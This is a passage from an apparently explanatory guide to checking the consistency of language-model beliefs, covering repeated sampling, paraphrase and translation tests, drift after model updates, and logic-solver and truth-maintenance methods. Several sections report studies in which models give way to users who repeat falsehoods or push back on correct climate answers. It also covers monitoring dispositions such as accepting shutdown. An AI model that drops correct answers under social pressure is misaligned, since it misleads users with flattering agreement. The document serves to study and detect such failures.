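When a model reasons at length, as many newer models do, its mistakes become more alike. Althoubi (2026) isolated this effect in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning. He sampled eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would be the same. For example, if five of the eight answers are wrong and four of those five match, the chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 60%.

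On a set of 500 maths problems, reasoning raised the larger model's average from 30% to 49%. The average rose for both models on all five benchmarks. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models mostly got wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The models made fewer mistakes, but their answers disagreed less when they did, which made each mistake harder for a checker to find. Sampling still worked fairly well overall, with entropy over the eight answers scoring an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 across eight open models. Weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

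Agreement was much less informative in Ding's data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52% of questions. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time. A small check of newer Claude models used 48 of the questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 42% of all questions and 36% of those with high agreement. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, the figures were 37% and 20%, so agreement was a better guide for the smaller model. Some of the questions seem to have faulty answer keys, which makes the models look worse than they are. In a forecasting test described later, 95% of one model's forecasts were identical across five passes, so repeating the questions exposed few inconsistencies.

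More samples can't fix this if the model's most likely answer is wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used some runs to estimate how likely each model was to give each wrong answer to a question, then used those probabilities to predict how much its wrong answers would agree in other runs. Treating each sample as an independent draw accounted for essentially all the agreement in five open models, but only 59% to 78% of it for GPT-4.1 on competition maths. Where samples behave like independent draws, taking more of them measures the probabilities more precisely but doesn't change them.

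Voting can lower the chance of a correct answer when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of GPQA problems for one small model and 65.7% for another, even though both models' average accuracy rose slightly.

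A monitor should therefore keep the minority answers as well as the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer in 5% of samples, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time and 50 samples about 8% of the time. A single correct answer among the wrong ones is enough to give the checker a contradiction to investigate.

### Changing the wording, the language or the context

Repeating a question in identical words shows only how much the answers to that wording vary. Suppose a checker asks ten times whether drug A is safe with drug B and gets ten yeses. It then asks ten times whether B is dangerous for someone taking A, and again gets ten yeses. Each set has an entropy of zero, but the 20 answers together split evenly between "safe" and "dangerous", with an entropy of 0.69. The model answered each question consistently, but it has no belief about the combination under the working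 definition, which requires a claim to be stable across ways of asking.

Ding studied a course whose members wrote their own prompts, which gives some idea of how often this happens. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one person on 50% of the GPQA questions, and for everyone who asked on 28%. So on 44% of the questions where at least one person got a confident error, someone else did not. Only 2.5 people on average asked each question, and some of the differences may come from chance or from unrecorded changes to the model. Even so, on more than half of the questions with a confident error, every run produced one, whoever wrote the prompt.

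Changing the order of multiple-choice options also changed many of the models' answers. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across three orders on only 56% of 48 questions, and the figure for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was 35%. Some of the models' apparent confidence came from a bias toward certain positions in the list.

Varying the prompt is less effective as a way to get better answers. Wang and colleagues found that voting over 40 rearranged prompts raised an older model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 samples from one prompt raised it to 27.7%. However, voting works only if the right answer wins, whereas a single informative disagreement is enough for a checker. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 signals, including stability under paraphrase, and reports an AUROC of 0.825 on its own benchmark, against 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. With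 that many signals combined, it is hard to say how much the paraphrases contributed.

Random noise may also make a model answer two wordings of a question differently. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares models' answers to altered descriptions of medical cases with their answers to repeated runs of the originals, using ten samples per prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of alteration, task and model, the answers differed by more than repetition would explain. This doesn't show that the model reacted to the specific detail that changed, because a harmless paraphrase can shift answers too. A checker needs repeated runs to measure the noise and paraphrases to measure the general effect of rewording.

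Translating the question changes its wording more drastically. *Found in Translation* (2025) gives an example in which a model answered a science question in English but gave an incomplete and incorrect answer in Hindi. A model may have learned a famous fact separately in many languages, so *ECLeKTic* (2025) uses facts that are little known in most languages, which makes consistency much harder to achieve.

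In medicine, some differences between a model's answers in different languages may be appropriate. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) contrasts research in which answers should be the same in every language with research in which they should fit the local setting. If two countries have different guidelines for drug A, a model that gives each patient the local advice hasn't contradicted itself. The checker should record the country as part of a claim's context before comparing translations.

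Other information in the prompt can also change how stable an answer is. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. A model may therefore answer reliably when given a document but invent an answer without one. To test a reply the model has already given, the checker should repeat the question with the original documents and conversation included. Asking again without them instead tests whether the model would make the same claim unaided.

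## Answers that change during a conversation or after a model update

Repeated sampling compares answers that a model gives at one moment. Answers can also change during a long conversation or after the developer updates the model. Some of these changes are corrections, so the checker has to find out why an answer changed before reporting a contradiction.

### When a user disagrees

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how seven models, all now old, respond when a user keeps repeating a falsehood. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one to a model 50 times in a row in a single conversation. The models affirmed the falsehood in between 0.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 12.3% (GPT-3.5)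 of their replies. GPT-3.5 accepted 3 of the 100 statements on the first prompt and 18 on the fiftieth, so a test with only one prompt per statement would have missed most of these failures.

In most conversations GPT-3.5 rejected the statement every time. In others it agreed throughout, or switched between agreeing and rejecting, either from early on or after holding out for a while. A checker can catch the switching without knowing any biology, because the user supplied nothing new between answers. When the model agrees throughout, its answers don't contradict each other, so the checker has to compare them with what the model says elsewhere. The researchers did this by pasting the false replies into new conversations with the same model. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, from University of Arizona News, reports that four models corrected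 all of their false replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four to correct.

Another part of the study used increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 was measured as the most persuadable model, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. An automated checker could easily record such an answer as a sincere claim.

For a November 2026 report, researchers from UNESCO and University College London challenged climate answers that 15 models had got right, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Every model gave way on some answers. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*), and roughly eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first disagreement.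 A monitor could therefore find most of these unstable answers by sending one sceptical message in a copy of the conversation.

Some answers would have changed even if the user hadn't challenged them, because models vary from run to run. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) controls for this in tests of eleven closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, by replaying each conversation with the challenge deleted. For example, if 30% of answers change with the challenge and 5% change without it, the challenge accounts for about 25 percentage points.

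The share of answers that change also doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "are you sure?", while accuracy fell by only 17% on average. Some reversals must have replaced a wrong answer with a right one or another wrong one. The UNESCO test couldn't detect changes from wrong to right because it challenged only correct answers.

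*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that any new claim in the prompt might sway a model, whether or not it comes from the user, and tests this by having the user and an outside source back different wrong answers. If the source matters little, an inaccurate document that an agent retrieves could mislead the model as much as an insistent user could, and a monitor that looked only for arguments with users would miss it.

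A checker can also look for a pattern across many challenges to a model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that a model should not, on average, defer more often on high-confidence answers than on low-confidence ones. This rule applies to both stubborn and deferential models, and the checker doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

### Changes that nobody argued for

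Answers can shift even when nobody objects to them. *From Drift to Coherence* had models generate a sequence of answers to the same multiple-choice question and found that their probabilities drifted early in the sequence. This breaks a rule called the martingale property. If pₜ is the probability a model gives a claim after t steps, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything seen so far] = pₜ

where E means the average over what might come next. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that drug A is safe with drug B. New evidence may move that figure up or down, but the model shouldn't expect it to move in a particular direction. If answering the question again reliably raises it to 80%, either the 70% or the 80% is unjustified, because the model has learned nothing about the drugs in between.

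Long conversations and large amounts of reading can shift a model's answers considerably. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. These figures don't measure error, because good arguments are a legitimate reason to change one's mind. A checker should therefore record what the model had read before it made a claim, particularly for agents that gather text without a user choosing it.

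Tests of this kind usually can't separate a change of belief from a lack of ability. If a model answers correctly at first and wrongly after several more steps of reasoning, it may have dropped its belief or simply found the later steps too hard. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, then checking whether the model's belief stays the same once the context has grown. In an invented example, a model asked to name any whole number from 1 to 5 might pick 4. After reasoning from that choice, it should still treat 4 as its answer, even though 2 would have been an equally good choice at the start.

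Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did make beliefs more consistent, but models with this training also made more logical errors. A monitor that only counted visible contradictions could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

### A choice that drifts while the answers stay compatible

In the yes-or-no guessing game that Luo and colleagues designed, where a model's secret target could drift without any contradiction, the model starts with ten candidates. Write f(q, e) for the true answer to question q about candidate e, and aᵢ for the model's answer to question i. After t questions, the candidates that fit everything the model has said are

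Cₜ = {e : f(qᵢ, e) = aᵢ for every i up to t}

The answers contradict each other only if Cₜ is empty. As long as it contains both the Arctic bear and the panda, the model can switch between them without contradicting its earlier answers. A question that separates the two doesn't expose the switch, because either answer leaves one of them in Cₜ. The checker can detect the switch only by asking for the target in side branches and comparing the replies.

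Random picking provides a baseline for the drift rates. A model that picked at random from the remaining candidates each time it was asked would name a different one 90% of the time with ten candidates left and 50% with two. GPT-4o's rate of about 43% in the number game is therefore not surprising for a model with no settled choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number at every turn, more often than random picking would produce, but the judge found no contradictions in its answers.

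Reducing visible contradictions didn't reliably reduce the drift. When DeepSeek-V3.1 played the number game with reasoning switched on, its contradiction rate fell from 81% to 29%, but the share of turns at which it changed its number rose from 38% to 54%. Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, in two ways. Training it to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to where they started cut the drift from 37% to 14% of turns, but the judge still found contradictions in every game. Training it to imitate the side-branch replies from contradiction-free games cut the contradiction rate to 14%, but the model still drifted at 32% of turns.

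The models kept to their chosen target much better when it was written in the conversation. A monitor can likewise require a model to write down its position first. For example, when a medical model answers a series of questions about one patient, its answers might fit two different diagnoses, and it could switch between them without anyone noticing. If it has to state a working diagnosis at the start, the checker can compare everything that follows with that diagnosis.

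### Asking the same questions after an update

A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing its name. A monitor can detect the effects by asking a fixed list of questions on a schedule and comparing the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early comparison of this kind in 2023, using the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that they found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version twice and found that its answers disagreed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, which gives an idea of how much answers vary when the model stays the same.

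*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, gives a simple measure of change between versions t and t+1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request from the test set and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering or declining. *RADE* warns that this measure misses a change in an answer's content when both versions answer. A belief monitor should therefore define gₜ(x) as the meaning of the answer, so that a change from "safe" to "dangerous" counts.

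Suppose the old version gives different answers to 50 of 1,000 questions when asked twice, and the new version's answers differ from the old version's on 80. The difference of 30 is about 2.7 times the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. This comparison doesn't show which of the 80 changes are real. Asking both versions each of those 80 questions ten more times, which takes 1,600 replies, can show which are real and whether the new version has changed its answers or only become less consistent.

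Comparing only the overall mix of answers is riskier because opposite changes can cancel out. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes standard drift-monitoring tools as using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measurements and the Population Stability Index for categorical answers. The index compares the share of each answer before and after. If 50 questions move from "yes" to "no" and another 50 move the other way, the shares stay the same and the index is zero, even though 100 answers have changed.

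Kaplan added several checks that other drift studies lack. He compared two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then created drift of known strength to see how small a shift the test could detect. To create the drift, he fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models on medical advice, varying the subtly harmful share from none to all. Each test question had six paraphrases. Because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to change together, Kaplan treated each question, not each paraphrase, as an independent measurement. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points, and adding questions improved its precision more than a better judge would have.

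Kaplan measured dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being shut down, rather than factual beliefs, but two of his findings probably apply to both. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions didn't move even though two of them had clearly shifted, so a monitor should report changes separately for each subject. In another test, one model's answers looked normal with reasoning on until the harmful share of its training data reached 90%, but shifted steadily with reasoning off as that share rose. A monitor should ask its questions with reasoning on and off, because an operator may switch it off to save money.

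There is less evidence on real updates. Kaplan mentions a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, but they didn't report how small a change their test could detect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. It suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, although ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

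An agent with memory can change its answers without any update, because its notes from earlier sessions become part of its context. The monitor can test for this by asking a copy with an empty memory the same questions. If the copy gives the old answers, the notes probably caused the change. This comparison works only if a model's beliefs are fairly stable across separate conversations, and Smolin and Wilder found some support for that. They had models reason about the same case several times independently. Beliefs inferred from one line of reasoning usually still helped predict the answers that followed a different one.

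### Telling a revision from a contradiction

Suppose a model said on Monday that drug A is safe with drug B and says on Friday that it isn't. The checker should first look at what information the model received between the two answers. A regulator's warning would justify the change, but a user saying "I don't think that's correct" would not. If the messages contain both, the checker can give the model the warning in a fresh conversation, without the user's opinion. If the model still says the combination isn't safe, the warning alone was enough to change its answer.

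The evidence that leads a model to change its answer may be false. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used a language model to generate fake citations and abstracts supporting both wrong and correct answers. A model that moves from a wrong answer to a right one because of a fake abstract has improved its answer for a bad reason, so the checker can't judge a revision by whether the final answer is correct. The checker should look up the source, which the model may have been unable to do during the conversation.

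The checker should next establish whether the model acknowledged the change. A model that contradicts an earlier claim without withdrawing it leaves the user with conflicting advice. But acknowledgement alone is weak evidence of a good revision, because a model that has merely given in can also say it was mistaken. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* notes that a model may even apologise while keeping its position. The checker therefore has to identify which claim the model withdrew and can't rely on the tone of the reply.

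Related answers provide a stronger test. If A is no longer safe with B, any treatment plan that combines them should change, while advice about unrelated drugs should stay the same. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that measures this. In one task, a model lists the faults in an electrical circuit that fit all the instrument readings so far. When a message corrects an earlier reading, some faults that the model had ruled out become possible again. A program works out the correct list after every message, so the benchmark can detect when the model fails to update, changes its list without a reason, or lets irrelevant text affect it.

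All three failures were common in Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model. On a similar task, guessing a hidden rule, it failed at least one of three attempts in 60% of the cases with a correction, 47% of those in which the list should have stayed the same and 84% of those with irrelevant text. Larger models did better but were still unreliable. In a pilot test with irrelevant text, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates of 20% to 47%. Written instructions on how to track the evidence helped little, but training that rewarded correct lists cut failures by 71% on average. Real conversations are harder to score because no program can compute exactly what a model should believe after reading, for example, a drug trial.

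Outside such closed worlds, a checker can still ask about related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that answers a model had repeated with perfect consistency could change under mildly distracting context, and they propose testing a belief together with related beliefs. In the drug example, the checker could ask what class B belongs to, which drugs people taking A should avoid, and what a patient already taking both should do. If only the original answer has changed, the model has probably conceded that one statement without revising the belief behind it.

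These tests have to be adapted for model updates, because a new model usually has no memory of what the old one said and so can't acknowledge the change. If the new version says that B has left class C, the checker can look for a regulator's decision to reclassify B and check whether the new version has also stopped applying class C's warnings to B. If the developer still runs the old version, the checker can then show it the decision. If the old version then agrees with the new one, new information is enough to explain the change. If it doesn't, the update may have altered how the model interprets evidence, and a person should review the case.

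## Checking a set of beliefs against logical rules

Asking a model about related facts only helps if the checker can work out how the correct answers should be logically related. A language model can check a few claims for consistency by reading them. A logic solver can check thousands of claims together without making errors of deduction, but it only accepts formulas, so the checker first has to translate the claims from English.

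The three drug claims translate like this:

1. Safe(A, B)
2. InClass(B, C)
3. For every drug x, if InClass(x, C), then Avoid(A, x)

A solver finds no contradiction here. It can derive Avoid(A, B) from claims 2 and 3, but "Avoid" and "Safe" are just two unconnected labels until somebody adds a rule that a human reader supplies without noticing:

4. For all drugs x and y, if Avoid(x, y), then not Safe(x, y)

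With this rule, Avoid(A, B) implies that A is not safe with B, which contradicts claim 1. If we call the three claims p, q and r, the conflict reduces to one constraint, "not p, or not q, or not r", which means that at least one of them is false.

### BeliefBank

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used constraints like this both to find conflicts among a model's answers and to correct the answers. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, a stream of yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. Their system stored each answer as a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight for the model's confidence, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The rules also had weights, because many have exceptions. For example, "If X is a dog, then X has a tail" might have a weight of 0.8.

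A solver then picks a label for every sentence so as to minimise

cost = λ × (total weight of the answers it flips) + (total weight of the rules it breaks)

The number λ, which the researchers tuned on separate data, sets how much weight the model's confidence gets relative to the rules. Choosing which answers to reject is a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which the model's answers are constraints that the solver can break by accepting a penalty. For example, Macaw's answers included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have broken several other rules, including one linked to Macaw's belief that a pine is a tree.

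Before each new question, the system also added three of the model's stored beliefs about the same animal or plant to the prompt, choosing those the new answer was most likely to contradict. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

The test used 2,612 rules and 12,525 sentences about 85 kinds of animal and plant. In the table, accuracy is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the system's beliefs obeyed. A rule applies if the system believes its "if" part.

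| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The accuracy gain is impressive, but Macaw's errors were unusually easy to catch. It answered yes to about 98% of the true sentences, but also to so many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", that only about 54% of its yes answers were correct. Rules that stop one thing from belonging to two incompatible categories catch this kind of error very well. The researchers also labelled only some of the sentences by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules the solver used, so the labels favoured the solver.

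The solver changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several rules treated such traits as weak evidence that something is a cat. Together, these rules outweighed the correct answer, so the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

Feedback improved the answers, but it is also unsuitable for a monitor. After the system showed Macaw its false belief that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw stopped answering that a poodle is a dog. A model that sees its earlier answers may repeat or extend its mistakes, which leaves the checker without an independent answer that could contradict them.

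### Repairing beliefs and raising an alarm

Suppose the model gives drug claims 1, 2 and 3 confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the solver can't break the rule connecting them. The solver removes as little total confidence as possible, so it drops only claim 3, the warning never to combine A with a class C drug. The repaired record is consistent and includes the claim that A is safe with B. If the warning was true, the repair has removed the only claim that could have protected a patient.

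This can easily happen even if the model's confidences are accurate. If they are treated as independent probabilities, and at least one claim is false, the chance that claim 3 is the only false one is about 51%, so the solver's repair is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The warning still has a 30% chance of being true. The chance that claim 1 is false has risen from 10% to about 18%, but the repaired record doesn't show this increase.

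Repetition can also change which claim the solver drops. If the record contains the warning twice, in different words, dropping both copies removes a total weight of 1.2, so the solver drops claim 2 instead. The second copy adds no new evidence about the drugs, so a checker that uses weights should merge repeated claims before it runs the solver.

BeliefBank is meant to improve question answering, so a repair that is usually right is worth making. A monitor needs to find the conflict and report it. It should keep every original claim, show the reviewer all three, and at most use the repair with the lowest penalty to suggest which claim to look up first. Kassner and colleagues also found that when a person corrected the wrong beliefs in BeliefBank after the first tenth of the questions, an average of about six beliefs, final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points beyond the effect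 of the corrections themselves.

### Where the rules come from

BeliefBank's rules came from existing databases of everyday facts, and the researchers filtered many of them by hand. This is feasible for subjects like dogs and pines, but a general-purpose model's statements cover far more subjects than anyone could write rules for.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced the hand-written rules with predictions from an entailment classifier. Its method, ConCoRD, takes several candidate answers to each question and uses the classifier to predict whether each pair of answers to different questions agrees or conflicts. It discards low-confidence predictions and passes the rest to a MaxSAT solver. In one example, a model's top answer for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia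 is Tbilisi. The classifier labels the two answers as conflicting, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's second choice.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's accuracy from 83.1 to 91.4, while the hand-written rules raised it only to 86.2. Macaw started from a higher score here than in the original BeliefBank test. The guessed rules may have worked better because ConCoRD could ignore doubtful ones. The gains were much smaller on real search questions, where the largest model's score rose from 33.2 to 35.1 when ConCoRD compared the model's answers with a relevant sentence from Wikipedia. ConCoRD would also miss the drug conflict, because each of its rules connects only two statements.

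In REFLEX, a later system described by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models with Rationality*, the model writes the rules. REFLEX prompts the model to explain why a possible answer might be true, then to say whether it believes each statement in the explanation and whether those statements imply the answer. To support "giraffes give live birth", for example, the model might offer "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". REFLEX then prompts it for reasons for those statements, and so on. Because a rule can have several premises, REFLEX can represent conflicts among three or more claims.

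On three sets of science questions, REFLEX's solver removed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the rule violations, which raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%. But accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. A developer therefore can't assume that a model has become more truthful when its beliefs become more consistent.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of the questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the system lacked a rule it needed. For example, it concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung because it lacked the rule that one lung is enough. Another 30% or so involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, and about 10% involved bad rules, such as one inferring that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do.

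Missing rules are harder to detect than bad ones, because a bad rule tends to produce a false alarm that a reviewer can trace back to it, while a missing rule produces no alarm. The model under test is a poor source of missing rules, since it can't write a rule about a drug interaction it has no information about. A monitor should also take rules from a different model and from expert-written sources, such as published lists of drug interactions.

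Developers can use the same kind of rules in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LoCo-LMs, a method that rewards a model for beliefs that obey given logical rules. If a developer does this, the monitor should also check rules that were not used in training, because a model's obeying the rules it was trained on is weaker evidence that its other beliefs are consistent.

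### Remembering reasons and failed combinations

Anyone keeping a growing record of claims needs a way to track which claims depend on which others. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that does this by storing a justification for each belief. When new information removes a justification, the program updates only the beliefs that relied on it. When the program finds a contradiction, it follows the justifications back to the assumptions responsible, which may have been made long before the most recent assumption. Doyle developed the idea further in a 1979 paper.

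Early truth maintenance systems kept a single consistent set of beliefs, so they had to resolve each contradiction before continuing. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system without this requirement. The system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions that support it and keeps a list of "nogoods", which are sets of assumptions that lead to a contradiction.

In the drug example, the label for Avoid(A, B) is {claim 2, claim 3}. A treatment plan that combines the two drugs might have the label {claim 1}. The system records {claim 1, claim 2, claim 3} as a nogood without deleting anything. It can then reject any set of assumptions containing all three claims without repeating the reasoning. Conclusions that depend on only one or two of these claims keep their labels, so the plan and the warning both stay in the record. If claims 40 and 41 later contradict each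 other, the system can record a second nogood. An ordinary solver would have missed this second conflict because of the first.

De Kleer developed this approach partly for finding faults in electronic circuits. The program predicts the circuit's readings by assuming every component works. If a prediction conflicts with a measurement, at least one component in a particular group must be faulty, and the engineer can choose the next measurement to narrow the group. A reviewer with three conflicting drug claims is in a similar position. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, also mentions "what-if" analysis, which would let the reviewer see what else changes if claim 1 is false.

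Remembering past failures saves a lot of work. In a small search problem that de Kleer analyses, trying every combination takes 24 lengthy calculations. Going back to the most recent choice after each failure takes 14, and he shows that eight of those were easy to avoid. But the number of possible assumption sets doubles with each new assumption, so a monitor would probably have to limit the labels to one conversation or one subject at a time.

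Several systems from 2026 apply truth maintenance to the notes that AI agents keep between tasks. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that recording the reasons for each verdict made an agent nearly as safe as one that checked everything, with 37% fewer verification calls. The agent had to record those reasons when it made the verdict, and recovering them afterwards is harder. *PACMI* (2026) relies on annotators to supply the links between memories and leaves finding them automatically to future work. In *TRACE* (2026), a language model proposes possible links, and a second step checks each one against the original observations. For example, a conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. Either step may miss a link.

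### Finding the smallest conflict to show a reviewer

A solver can keep everything it has already deduced when a new claim arrives, because adding a claim can only rule out possibilities. Withdrawing a claim is harder, because some deductions may have relied on it. The usual solution is to give each claim a switch. The solver stores "if switch 17 is on, claim 17 is true" and runs with the relevant switches on. Turning switch 17 off withdraws the claim without discarding any deductions.

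When the claims conflict, the solver reports a set of switches that can't all be on. Logicians call the corresponding claims an unsatisfiable core. A core can contain claims that aren't needed for the conflict. To eliminate them, the checker removes each claim in turn and puts it back only if the remaining claims no longer conflict. For a core of five claims that includes the three about drugs, five checks are enough to produce a minimal inconsistent set. The reviewer should also see the rules the solver used, because the mistake may be in rule 4 rather than in anything the model said.

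Salla and colleagues, whose running record of commitments appeared earlier, combine these techniques. Their program reuses the solver's work between questions. When an answer causes a contradiction, the program extracts a core, shows it to the model and asks the model to revise the answer. They tested the program on scheduling, access rules and similar cases, each with about five related questions.

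DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, answered 80% of the individual questions correctly, but only 56% of its sets of answers were consistent. Taking a majority vote over 20 samples per question raised the share of consistent sets to 63%, because each question was voted on separately. With the solver and the repairs, 94% of the sets were consistent and accuracy rose to 85%, in a little over half the time that voting took.

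The 94% is partly due to the design, since the program drops a commitment and answers "unknown" if two attempts at repair fail. The 56% is more informative for a monitor, because it means that 44% of the sets contained contradictions before any repair, even though most individual answers were right. The program also tends to keep earlier answers when it makes repairs, so an early mistake can force the model to give up a later, correct answer.

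### When the translation is wrong

A solver's proof applies only to the formulas it receives. Salla and colleagues checked a sample of their translations into logic by hand and found that roughly 91% to 95% were correct, depending on the subject. They give the sample size as 100 cases in one place and 160 in another. Failed translations usually led to the answer "unknown", which prevents false alarms but leaves the claim out of the record.

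These losses add to those from extracting claims. By the earlier estimate, extraction captures all three claims in about two-thirds of three-claim contradictions. If each translation is then correct 93% of the time, the solver receives correct translations of all three claims in only just over half of cases. This rough estimate combines results from two very different tests, and ordinary conversation is probably harder to translate than Salla and colleagues' carefully structured cases.

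Moral advice can be much harder to check. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models four dilemmas, such as whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. They wrote nine prompts for each dilemma, three reflecting each of three ethical theories, which judge an act by duties, outcomes or the character of the person acting. Human annotators and agents built on Google's Gemini translated the 108 answers into modal logic, which can express what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then compared pairs of answers that the same model gave to the same dilemma under the same theory.

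They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the dementia dilemma with duty-based prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Over the whole study, the detailed results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. The rates were 25% for duties, 19% for outcomes and 8% for character. (The study's own averages for the last two are 22% and 14%, which don't match its detailed results.)

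Some of the 19 may not be contradictions. In one reported conflict, Llama first said that the morality of the lie depends on motivations and consequences, and in another answer that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this pair as inconsistent because the two conditions differ in meaning. But both answers can be true, and a solver would find no contradiction between their formulas.

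Another conflict concerns how to divide a library budget. Llama called giving money to small rural branches "morally correct", which the translation turned into an obligation. In a second answer, Llama said that favouring busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable" on utilitarian grounds, but then preferred a more equal approach. The translation turned the first part of that answer into a permission to favour busy branches, which clashes with the obligation. The original answers conflict much less than the formulas do. Hedges like "could be" are hard to express in true-or-false formulas, which is one reason to ask models for probabilities instead.

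Before raising an alarm, the checker can test a translation by turning the formula back into a plain question for the model. In the library case, the question could be whether favouring the busy branches would be wrong. If the answer is no, "obligatory" was probably too strong a translation of "morally correct". If the answer is yes, the reviewer can compare it directly with the model's earlier statement that favouring them could be justifiable.

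## Checking whether stated probabilities fit together

A probability can express uncertainty that a true-or-false formula leaves out. Suppose a model gives the three drug claims probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%. At most two of the claims can be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 200%. These add up to 190%, so they are compatible. A checker that counted every claim above 50% as a belief would still report a contradiction, because the claims can't all be true.

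Stated probabilities are coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. The confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% from the earlier repair example are incoherent, because they add up to 230%.

### Betting against the model

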